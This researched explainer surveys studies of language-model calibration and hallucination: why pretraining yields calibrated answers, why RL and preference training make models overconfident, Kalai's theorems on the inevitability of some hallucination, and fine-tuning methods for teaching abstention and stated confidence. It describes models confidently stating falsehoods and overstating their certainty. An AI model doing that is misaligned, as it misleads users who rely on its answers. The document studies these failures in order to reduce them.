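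The correction also has to be easy, which is not obvious because a model writes one token at a time. An answer that begins with "The" could still name any city, so to make Canberra less likely overall, the model has to adjust the probabilities of its first token. It therefore needs to work out how confident it is before it has written anything, and then, for each possible token, how likely an answer that continues with that token is to name Canberra. In the example above, the probability of the token "Canberra" would be multiplied by 0.64 and that of "Sydney" by 1. If 70% of the answers beginning with "The" name Canberra, the probability of "The" would be multiplied by 0.75. The model would then rescale these probabilities too.

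Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make this adjustment if it has access to those confidences, so a model that can already compute them needs only a little extra circuitry. It is still a conjecture that training would learn that circuitry.

If this argument is right, a base model will be semantically calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It doesn't have to know the right answer. For example, a model that would answer Canberra in 35 of 50 attempts and Sydney in 12 has to be able to predict roughly those shares. Pretraining should then have adjusted them to match how often such answers are right.

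"Right" here means matching the answer in the data. The theory applies to questions that resemble the training text, and for ordinary trivia the usual answer in that text is mostly true. TruthfulQA consists of questions whose usual answer is false, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised to find models miscalibrated on it, although they didn't test this. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on TruthfulQA, but their model chose from lettered options, which is a different task from answering freely.

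### More than 650 tests

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematical problems, GSM8K, which is at primary-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly at competition level. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after reasoning step by step. Every prompt contained five solved examples.

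Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or in a sentence. On the competition-level problems, for instance, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights had calibration errors of about 0.03 or less, which means their confidence differed from their accuracy by roughly three percentage points or less on average. These models often got such problems wrong when they had to answer at once, but their answers varied about as much as they should have, given how often they were wrong.

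Size made little difference. Even models with fewer than a billion weights were mostly well calibrated, and among base models answering directly, accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improves with size, but they measured probabilities for lettered options. Small models may have trouble linking a letter to the option it stands for, a problem that would disappear when they can answer in their own words, though neither study tests this explanation.

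Step-by-step reasoning broke calibration in mathematics, as the theory predicts, because a model usually can't foresee the result of its reasoning before it starts. Base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 results was almost always right, but its share of the 50 was often low because many individual attempts went wrong. If 25 attempts reach the right answer and the other 25 are spread over various errors, the semantic confidence is only 50%, even though the most common answer is right. The same base models were calibrated on the same kind of problem when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself was not the cause.

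The researchers also tested the condition about foresight more directly. They took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained a small add-on for each to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, which answers the model would give and how often. They did this for all three answer styles, making 15 cases. Where the add-on predicted the answers well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. The cases where both were poor were those with step-by-step reasoning and the one where the smallest model answered in full sentences. This result is consistent with the theory, which the test could have contradicted, but 15 related cases are not many, and a correlation doesn't prove the mechanism.

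Image classifiers trained with a similar loss are sometimes badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how developers decide when to stop training. Classifier developers care about the number of errors, so they often keep training while the loss on images outside the training set gets worse. Language model developers watch the equivalent loss on text and stop before it rises.

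### What goes wrong in post-training

The instruction-tuned models in these tests were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. One comparison covered the base model Mistral-7B, a version of it after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. The other two, which had both learned with the next-token loss, were better calibrated.

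A right-or-wrong reward gives a simple example of why another objective can do this. Suppose that on a large set of questions a model hesitates between two answers, of which the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

The average reward is 0.52 at q = 0.6, where the next-token loss is lowest, and reaches its maximum of 0.60 at q = 1. The reward therefore pushes the model to give the first answer every time, so its semantic confidence rises to 100% although it is right only 60% of the time. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) blames the same feature of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward ignores confidence and so has no penalty for being confidently wrong.

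For a user who asks only once, though, the second model is better, because it is right 60% of the time instead of 52%. But its answers no longer vary, so their spread no longer shows how unsure the model was. Another problem with preference training is that raters tend to favour confident answers.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which fine-tuning on instructions damaged calibration significantly, more so the longer it lasted, and RLHF afterwards made little difference. Some kinds of machine-written training data did more harm than others, while methods that train only a small number of weights did less harm.

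The two results may be compatible. The next-token loss favours calibration on the data a model is training on, and a few thousand polished example answers are not much like the questions in a trivia test. If a model trains on those examples many times, its loss on them keeps falling while its loss on other text may rise, as happens with image classifiers. The details of the fine-tuning could then matter as much as the choice of loss. Nakkiran and colleagues have since broadened their claim. In the abstract of their November 2025 version they blamed "RL instruction-tuning", while in the ICLR 2026 abstract they refer to instruction-tuning procedures in general.

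Fine-tuning can restore some of the calibration lost in reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, and trains it further on the same data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence. More reinforcement learning made the model more accurate, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without correcting the confidence. However, the data included exercises in which the model evaluated its own answers, so these results are evidence about training aimed at calibration, not about fine-tuning in general.

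### Telling the user

Semantic confidence is calculated from 50 answers, but a user normally sees only one. If a calibrated base model has a semantic confidence of 60% in "Canberra", it will give that answer in about six of ten conversations and name another city in the rest, perhaps in the same unhedged sentence each time. Finding the 60% figure means asking the question 50 times and counting the answers, which takes 50 times as much computing as a single answer.

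Saying "I am 60% sure" is a different task, because the model must put information about its own possible answers into words. The theorem doesn't show whether a model can do this, and Nakkiran and colleagues leave stated confidence outside the scope of their work. As with other hedges, a base model's best prediction of the number may be how sure people usually claim to be.

Without special training, the confidence levels that models state are not very informative. They cluster around a few values and separate right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities do, according to work cited in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a seemingly conflicting 2023 finding that the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was better calibrated than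 their token probabilities. Both can be true, because post-training may push all of a model's token probabilities too high while keeping those of right answers above those of wrong ones. The probabilities would then rank answers well but overstate the chance that each is right.

Some evidence suggests that the model has the underlying information and lacks only the step of putting it into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a pattern in the activations of base models that corresponds to confidence. Adding this pattern to the activations of the instruction-tuned versions changed the confidence they stated in all three model families, so at least part of the base model's signal had survived post-training. Adjusting the stated confidence to match an internal signal of accuracy also made it better calibrated.

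*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated statements of confidence to a small group of components whose effect doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. All the models in that study were instruction-tuned, so its results can't show whether post-training created these components or only strengthened them. Comparing the same model before and after each stage of training would help settle this.

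Developers can train models to state their confidence, but even an accurate number only helps if somebody acts on it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes. A model that is 60% confident that the answer is Canberra could say so, look the answer up or decline to answer, but calibration alone doesn't make it do any of these.

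## Why does a good predictor still state falsehoods?

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use a sentence like "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna" to distinguish good predictions from true statements. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" or "salad" next, since both are good guesses. But if a model writes a whole sentence about who ate what, where, when and why, the sentence is almost certainly false, because the model has no information about what a particular person had for lunch.

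Models repeat the superstition about broken mirrors because people have often written it down. But Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that predicts well must hallucinate certain kinds of facts even if all its training text is true. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and to training text in which people sometimes write "I don't know".

Their main example is birthdays. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. According to OpenAI's preprint of the paper, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, but his birthday is in autumn.

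### From judging statements to making them

Some models never state falsehoods, such as one that answers every question with "I don't know" or one that repeats random sentences from an error-free training text. Both are poor predictors, so Kalai and colleagues set out to show that good prediction itself leads to errors. They compared what a model generates with how well it can tell valid statements from invalid ones.

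Let X be a finite set of plausible texts, made up of the valid texts V and the errors E. The sets V and E contain |V| and |E| texts, respectively. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives the errors zero probability. The trained model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

Now imagine a classification task in which half of the examples are valid texts drawn from p and the other half are errors, picked from E with equal probability. A language model can do this task without extra training, because it already assigns every text a probability. It labels a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The share of examples it labels wrongly is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Theorem 1 is

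err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, compares the model's output with its training text. If T is the set of texts that the model labels valid, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the absolute difference between the shares of generated text and training text that fall in T.

Suppose the only plausible texts are 365 sentences, each giving Ines Halvorsen a different birthday, and the model has seen none of them. The best it can do is give each sentence a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every sentence an error, including the true one. The true sentence makes up half the examples in the task, so mislabeling it makes err_iiv 1/2. No sentence is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

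The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the model's mistakes in the task are errors that it labels valid. Each of these appears in the task with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the model labels errors. If 30% of the training text falls below the threshold, the model mislabels that text, which is 15% of all the examples because only half of them come from the training text. About 30% of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold, give or take δ. Very little of that output can be valid, because it includes at most |V| valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. So the model generates errors at least 30% of the time, minus |V|/|E| and δ, and that 30% is twice the 15% it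 mislabels. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

The bound is useful when there are far more errors than valid texts, as with birthdays. On a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is 1, and subtracting it usually leaves a bound of zero or less. The bound also depends on whether there is a pattern to learn. Spelling has patterns, so a model can learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", and err_iiv is low. It is higher for birthdays because no pattern connects a person's name with their birthday.

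### A different kind of calibration

Kalai and colleagues describe a model as calibrated when δ, the distribution gap, is small. δ compares the share of training text with the share of generated text to which the model gives a probability above one cut-off. The calculation doesn't check whether answers are right, so a small δ doesn't mean that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a gap of zero without having learned anything.

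Pretraining should make the gap small for much the same reason that it should make confidence match accuracy. The earlier formula for the change in loss applies, with p̂(T) in place of the model's confidence and p(T) in place of its accuracy. Unless the gap is zero, making all the texts in T slightly more or less likely lowers the loss. This again assumes that the network can represent the adjustment and that training finds it.

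*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Kalai, checks the theorem against models that never err. A perfect copy of the training distribution has no gap and makes no errors, but learning one would take an unrealistic amount of data. A model that only writes "I don't know" also makes no errors, but it has a large gap, 0.95 if the phrase makes up 5% of the training text. This model labels all other valid texts as errors, so err_iiv is 0.475, and twice that minus the gap is zero.

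### Facts that appear once

To derive a prediction about hallucination from the theorem, Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. In their model, each question c has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers and independently of all other questions. The training data consist of N question-and-answer pairs, in which each answer is either correct or "I don't know". Both count as valid. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c.

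A model can memorise the answers it has seen, so the problem is the questions whose answers it hasn't seen. We can estimate how common these are from the training data. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once, he should expect about a 20% chance that the next bird belongs to a new species. Kalai and colleagues apply this estimate, which Alan Turing devised, to facts. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples.

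The training data contain no information about the answers to unseen questions. The proof can therefore treat each correct answer as if someone picked it at random after training had finished. Whichever dates the model has labelled valid or invalid for an unseen person, it will then be wrong in half of the classification task on average. Doubling this, as in Theorem 1, gives an error rate close to the share of questions that are new, which is close to the singleton rate. Theorem 3 adds the corrections. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

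err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N accounts for chance in which facts end up in the training data.

For birthdays, each question has 364 wrong answers. With a singleton rate of 20%, the bound depends heavily on the number of training examples:

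| | N = 10,000 | N = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2/364 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 90.3% | 1.5% |
| Lower bound on the error rate, before subtracting δ | −70.8% | 18.0% |

With 10,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore useless. If δ is zero, it rises above zero at roughly 330,000 examples, and with 100 million the model must give a wrong date in at least 18% of its responses. If δ is 0.05, that minimum falls to 13%.

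Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound can't be raised much. They describe a method that memorises every answer in the training data. For a new person, it outputs "I don't know" at the same rate as the training text and otherwise gives a random date. Its gap is zero, and with 100 million examples its error rate is at most 20.1%.

The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. If 80 million of the 100 million examples were about Einstein and the other 20 million were each about a different person, the singleton rate would be 20%, although nearly everyone in the data appeared only once. The 20% is also an assumption. Kalai and Vempala similarly assume, without counting, that half of all posts about people's lunches state a fact that appears nowhere else. Obituaries and the minutes of town meetings probably contain many such facts, and developers may create more when they remove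 duplicates from training text.

By contrast, facts about country capitals, such as Canberra being the capital of Australia, appear in so many documents that their singleton rate should be zero. The bound is then negative, which removes this reason to expect errors but doesn't guarantee that models get capitals right.

A model could avoid hallucinating about birthdays by memorising every date it has seen and saying "I don't know" about everyone else. Its error rate would be zero. But the training distribution also includes dates for people the model hasn't seen, and the model would never give those dates. Its distribution gap would therefore be about 0.20, just enough to cancel the singleton rate in the bound. Its confidence could still be perfectly calibrated, because it would answer only when certain and always be right.

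A model that says "I don't know" whenever it doesn't know the answer must depart from the distribution of its training text, which raises its next-token loss. If a new document gave an unfamiliar person's birthday, this model would have assigned the date a probability of zero, and its loss would be infinite. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because they would reflect the limits of the writers' knowledge rather than the model's.

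### Testing the prediction

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tests Kalai and Vempala's original bound, in which the hallucination rate is at least the share of one-off facts minus a measure of miscalibration. This measure resembles the distribution gap but uses many probability bands instead of one cut-off. Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often the records repeated.

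As the share of one-off records rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' generated records that were false rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too. A model trained only on one-off facts can hallucinate half the time if its miscalibration is at least about 0.5.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately made some models less calibrated. They counted 312 of the 5,000 training statements, about 6%, an extra time. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases, and reduced it most where one-off facts were common. The benefit disappeared when they repeated nearly all of the statements, because that left the relative frequencies almost unchanged.

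They also fine-tuned small neural networks on invented biographies. In T5-Small, an older Google model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions held steady, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. In GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of current chatbots, repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse, but repeating them early reduced it by 8% to 10%.

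The experiments support the predicted relationship in small models with artificial data, but they are weaker evidence that repetition is a good remedy. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models generated freely, and they warn that a model may produce the facts it has seen repeated more often. A model could then lower its hallucination rate by writing about fewer things, like one that only repeats sentences from its training text.

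### Errors that the bound leaves out

Most real facts are less arbitrary than those in Theorem 3. If someone always eats lunch at the same café, it is easy to guess where they ate last Tuesday, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that such predictable eaters would reduce hallucination. A person's name can also help a model guess their birthplace, though not their birthday. For facts with partial patterns like these, the singleton rate may overstate how often a model has to be wrong.

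Other assumptions probably make the bound too low. One is that users' questions come from the same distribution as the questions in the training data, and another is that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when these assumptions fail, but they don't prove it.

The bound also doesn't estimate how many falsehoods a model copies, because it assumes that the training text contains none. The superstition about mirrors appears many times, so its singleton rate is zero. Even a perfect predictor would repeat it about as often as people do. OpenAI lists errors in the training data as a separate cause of hallucination but doesn't analyze them formally.

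Some errors occur because a model is badly suited to a task, not because it lacks a fact. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three each time. Counting letters is hard partly because a model receives such a word as a few tokens, perhaps "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

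Kalai and colleagues have another bound for questions with exactly one valid answer among C options:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt

Here opt is the lowest error rate that any classifier based on that type of model could achieve on the "is it valid" task. The paper's example is the trigram model, an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", because the choice depends on the "She" or "He" at the start of the sentence, which is not one of those two words. With two options and an opt of 1/2, it must be wrong at least half of the time, however much text it is trained on. Invented references may also be due more to poor models than to missing facts, since most publications appear repeatedly in the training text.

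Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for errors in models that had the necessary facts. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one detail that ruled one of them out. For example, if the choice is between Einstein and Fermi, the description might mention a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, each with less and more reasoning and without web search. The models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases.

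Hu and colleagues also asked the models directly about the deciding fact, with one question for each scientist. In the cases where a model chose the wrong scientist, it had answered both questions correctly 36% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the setting, and both incorrectly at most 5.5% of the time. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and setting had no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

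They attribute these errors to strong associations in the training text, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, which can override a detail in the question. They couldn't confirm this without access to the training data. The results don't support the simpler explanation that models pick the more famous person, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The results show that a model can state a falsehood even when it has learned the fact that would have prevented it. They don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because the questions were designed to be confusing and required a choice between two names. Theorem 1 still applies to these errors, since it holds whatever the reason for misclassification, but the singleton rate doesn't predict them.

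### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable, and several magazine articles have said the same. OpenAI replies that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only what those covered, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala also say that, despite their paper's title, their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. The result applies to models that stay close to the distribution of their training text, as base models tend to, and later training can move a model away from that distribution.

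Much of the disagreement is about whether a model is allowed to abstain. No practical computer can reliably decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, so a system that must always give an answer will get some of these messages wrong, but a system that can say "I don't know" can avoid those errors. Computational limits therefore rule out a model that answers every question correctly, but not one that never states a falsehood.

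The database program offers little reassurance, though, because it can answer only the questions on its list. OpenAI cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas that suggests a more general trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. These results are about perfection, but most users would be satisfied with an assistant that hallucinated very rarely.

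Such an assistant would have to recognise that it has never seen Ines Halvorsen's birthday and decline to guess, while still answering questions it can work out from what it has learned. Experiments by Kadavath and colleagues suggest that models can partly predict which questions they will get right. Pretraining doesn't reward them for abstaining on the others, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests developers use afterwards don't either, because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

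## What does fine-tuning on example answers teach a model about what it does not know?

Developers could use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to admit ignorance by including examples in which the answer is "I don't know", but it is hard to decide which questions should get that answer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why in a 2023 talk at Berkeley, which the technology news site The Decoder summarised. He compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts and described fine-tuning as teaching the model what to do with the graph. An example that asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and answers "Sci-Fi" probably just teaches the model to state a fact it already has.

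Another of his example questions is what the spin-off film about Han Solo is called. Suppose a developer fine-tunes two models on this question, and only one of them had text about the film *Solo* in its pretraining data.

| Example answer | Effect on the model that knows the film | Effect on the model that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "Solo" | Learns to state what it knows | Learns to name a film without knowing the answer |
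| "I don't know" | Learns to withhold what it knows | Learns to admit that it doesn't know |

Either answer teaches one model a good habit and the other a bad one. Checking the examples for errors doesn't solve this, because "Solo" is the correct answer. The people who write the examples usually can't tell what a model knows, and Schulman thought the problem remained when another model wrote the examples. Developers had begun training small models on ChatGPT's answers, and he predicted that these models would learn to hallucinate more because they know less than ChatGPT.

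Leo Gao had made a similar argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), about any model that learns by imitating people. Suppose that a person writes x after seeing some information h, which the model can't see. The model imitates that person best by giving x the probability

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), over all possible h

Sampling from this distribution amounts to guessing h and then writing as confidently as someone who had seen it. When a model continues a nurse's note, for example, h is the dose on her chart, and the model in effect makes up a dose and writes as if it had read it there. Gao also described the reverse case, where a model that knows more than the person imitates the person's ignorance. He thought this was less dangerous, though it could mislead developers about what the model can do.

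### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether true but unfamiliar answers do this kind of damage. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and first checked which facts the model could already recall. They asked it each question with ten prompts, each containing four solved examples, and collected 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, which was the case for 36% of the facts. For another 24%, the model's top answer was right with all ten prompts.

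The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and fine-tuned the model on each for up to 50 passes. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. Because the model always gave an answer, lower accuracy meant more false answers.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them beforehand made little difference. With further training they did a lot. When half of the examples were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. A simple formula fitted the results well:

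accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the training set is unknown examples and the model learns them all, its accuracy should therefore fall by about four points, close to the drop the researchers observed.

The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown. On test facts that the base model had got right with every prompt, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained for just as long on well-known facts still got 98.4% of the same test facts right, so the length of training can't explain the loss.

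The harm also extended to seven types of fact that were not in the training data. For example, training the model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowing, as Schulman predicted.

Another possible explanation is that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more likely even in unrelated contexts, a finding cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). One of the unknown facts in PaLM's training data was that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County. A model trained on this fact 50 times might start to give Hubbard County as the location of other places too, without having learned anything about guessing in general. Accuracy on new questions would fall under either explanation.

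Fifty passes is also far more than developers normally use, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. However, they cite similar results from shorter training runs on multiple-choice questions. They also cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on text written by a pretrained model, either alone or with the ability to look things up. Text from the model with lookup made the fine-tuned model less factual, presumably because it contained facts the fine-tuned model didn't know. Meta took such findings into account when it fine-tuned Llama 3, choosing examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

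Training on only the easiest facts is not necessarily best. Gekhman and colleagues got the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, by training on facts that the base model's top answer got right with some prompts but not others. Training only on facts it always got right gave 40.5%. Most of the difference came from test facts that the base model had also got right with only some prompts, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. Fine-tuning evidently helped the model use knowledge that it had previously produced unreliably.

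### What a guess looks like

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), provides more direct evidence of a learned habit. A model can't work out the answer to an unfamiliar training question, but it can lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to be. The best single prediction for all of them gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency, just as a predictor that sees "Canberra" nine times in ten should give it a probability of 0.9. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess", and predicted that a fine-tuned model would give it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

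They tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first copy's training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second copy's data, half of these answers were B and half were C. Both copies favoured the correct letter when a test question was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second towards 50% B and 50% C. A general shift towards B and C in the second copy should have appeared on familiar questions as well.

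Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned three copies on trivia questions. The first learned the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second learned to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it gave that answer more often as familiarity fell. The third was trained on "I don't know" equally often, but regardless of what the model knew, and it abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So a developer who adds a few thousand refusals to the training data without checking what the model knows may only teach the model to refuse at random.

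Longer answers are harder to correct in this way. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on existing plot summaries, an automated fact-checker judged only 45% of the facts in the model's summaries to be true. The model described *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, as a show about a small yellow dog. "I don't know" would be a poor example answer for a film that the model partly knows. A better answer would include only the details the model knows, but somebody would have to write it separately for each model.

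### Labelling a model's own gaps

For short answers, developers can find gaps in a model's knowledge by testing it. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask the model every question in the training set before they fine-tune it. They put the questions it answers correctly into a "certain" set and the others into an "uncertain" set.

The researchers then write a training example for each question, containing the question, the correct answer, a second question asking whether the model is sure, and the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure". If a model correctly names the Han Solo film, its example ends with "I am sure". If another model names *Rogue One*, its example still gives "Solo" as the answer but ends with "I am unsure". The researchers fine-tune the model on these examples with the usual next-token loss. The finished model answers a question and then adds "I am sure" or "I am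 unsure", so a developer can withhold the answers marked unsure.

The "unsure" examples still contain facts that the model didn't know, which is harmful if Schulman's argument is right. The damage may be small, because Zhang and colleagues go through the data only once, and Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn few unknown facts early in training. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

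Asking a question once is a rough test of whether a model knows the answer. If a model guesses at random on questions with four options, about a quarter of them will be labelled "certain". Another variant of R-Tuning asks the model each question ten times and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers "uncertain". This generally worked better, although a question would still be labelled "certain" if the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times.

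Gekhman and colleagues provide figures for what such labelling gains and costs. They took the training set in which half of the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". Multiplying their accuracy figures by the share of questions answered gives these results at the best stopping point:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
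| True answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Wrong answers fell by 34.6 percentage points and right answers by 6.7, so the model avoided about five wrong answers for every right one it lost. That is worthwhile wherever a false answer does more harm than no answer, but the model refused some questions it could have answered. The new labels also prevented the damage from long training. After 50 passes, the model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered.

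It is less clear how well the habit carries over to new subjects. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights on half of the subjects in each of two datasets and tested them on the other half. They measured average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in four of the six comparisons. The largest model gained the most, rising from 64.1 to 77.3 on one dataset and from 67.4 to 77.4 on the other. But the middle-sized model did worse on one dataset, scoring 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 with ordinary fine-tuning.

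Models trained on five datasets together also did better on a sixth, which they hadn't seen, than models given ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusing is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task. That seems too strong for small models, given two losses in six comparisons, but the results suggest that larger models can learn a general skill.

### Learning to state a degree of doubt

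A model that can only answer or abstain cannot express a 55% chance of being right. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to give its confidence as a number. They used arithmetic because the problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so imitating human doubt would not produce accurate confidence levels.

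The researchers had GPT-3 answer about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions and sorted them into types, for instance by the number of digits. Each answer's training label was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 30% of a type right, every answer of that type was labeled "30%", whether or not it was correct. The label can therefore be wrong for individual questions. For example, GPT-3 could get 10 × 10 right and still receive a low label because it failed at most products of two-digit numbers.

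They then tested the model on two kinds of questions that were not in the training data. One kind had several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", and the other involved multiplication and division. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

| Source of the confidence | Several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
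| Number stated after fine-tuning | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens, without fine-tuning | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| The same number for every answer | 31.1 | 8.5 |

The stated numbers were the best of the three on the first test and the worst on the second. Lin and colleagues put more weight on a different score, which also rewards a model for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. By that score, the stated numbers were again the best on the first test and about equal to the constant number on the second. They call the model "moderately calibrated" on new kinds of questions, which seems fair for the first test but generous for the second.

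Some of the error came from the training data. GPT-3 had a median accuracy of 21% on the training questions and 65% on the questions with several correct answers, so it had learned to state percentages that were too low for the second group. It also seemed to state only percentages that had appeared in training. Still, GPT-3 did almost as well without fine-tuning when the prompt contained 50 labelled examples. Fifty examples can't teach a model much about its own arithmetic, so GPT-3 probably already had some information about how likely its answers were to be right and only needed to learn how to report it.

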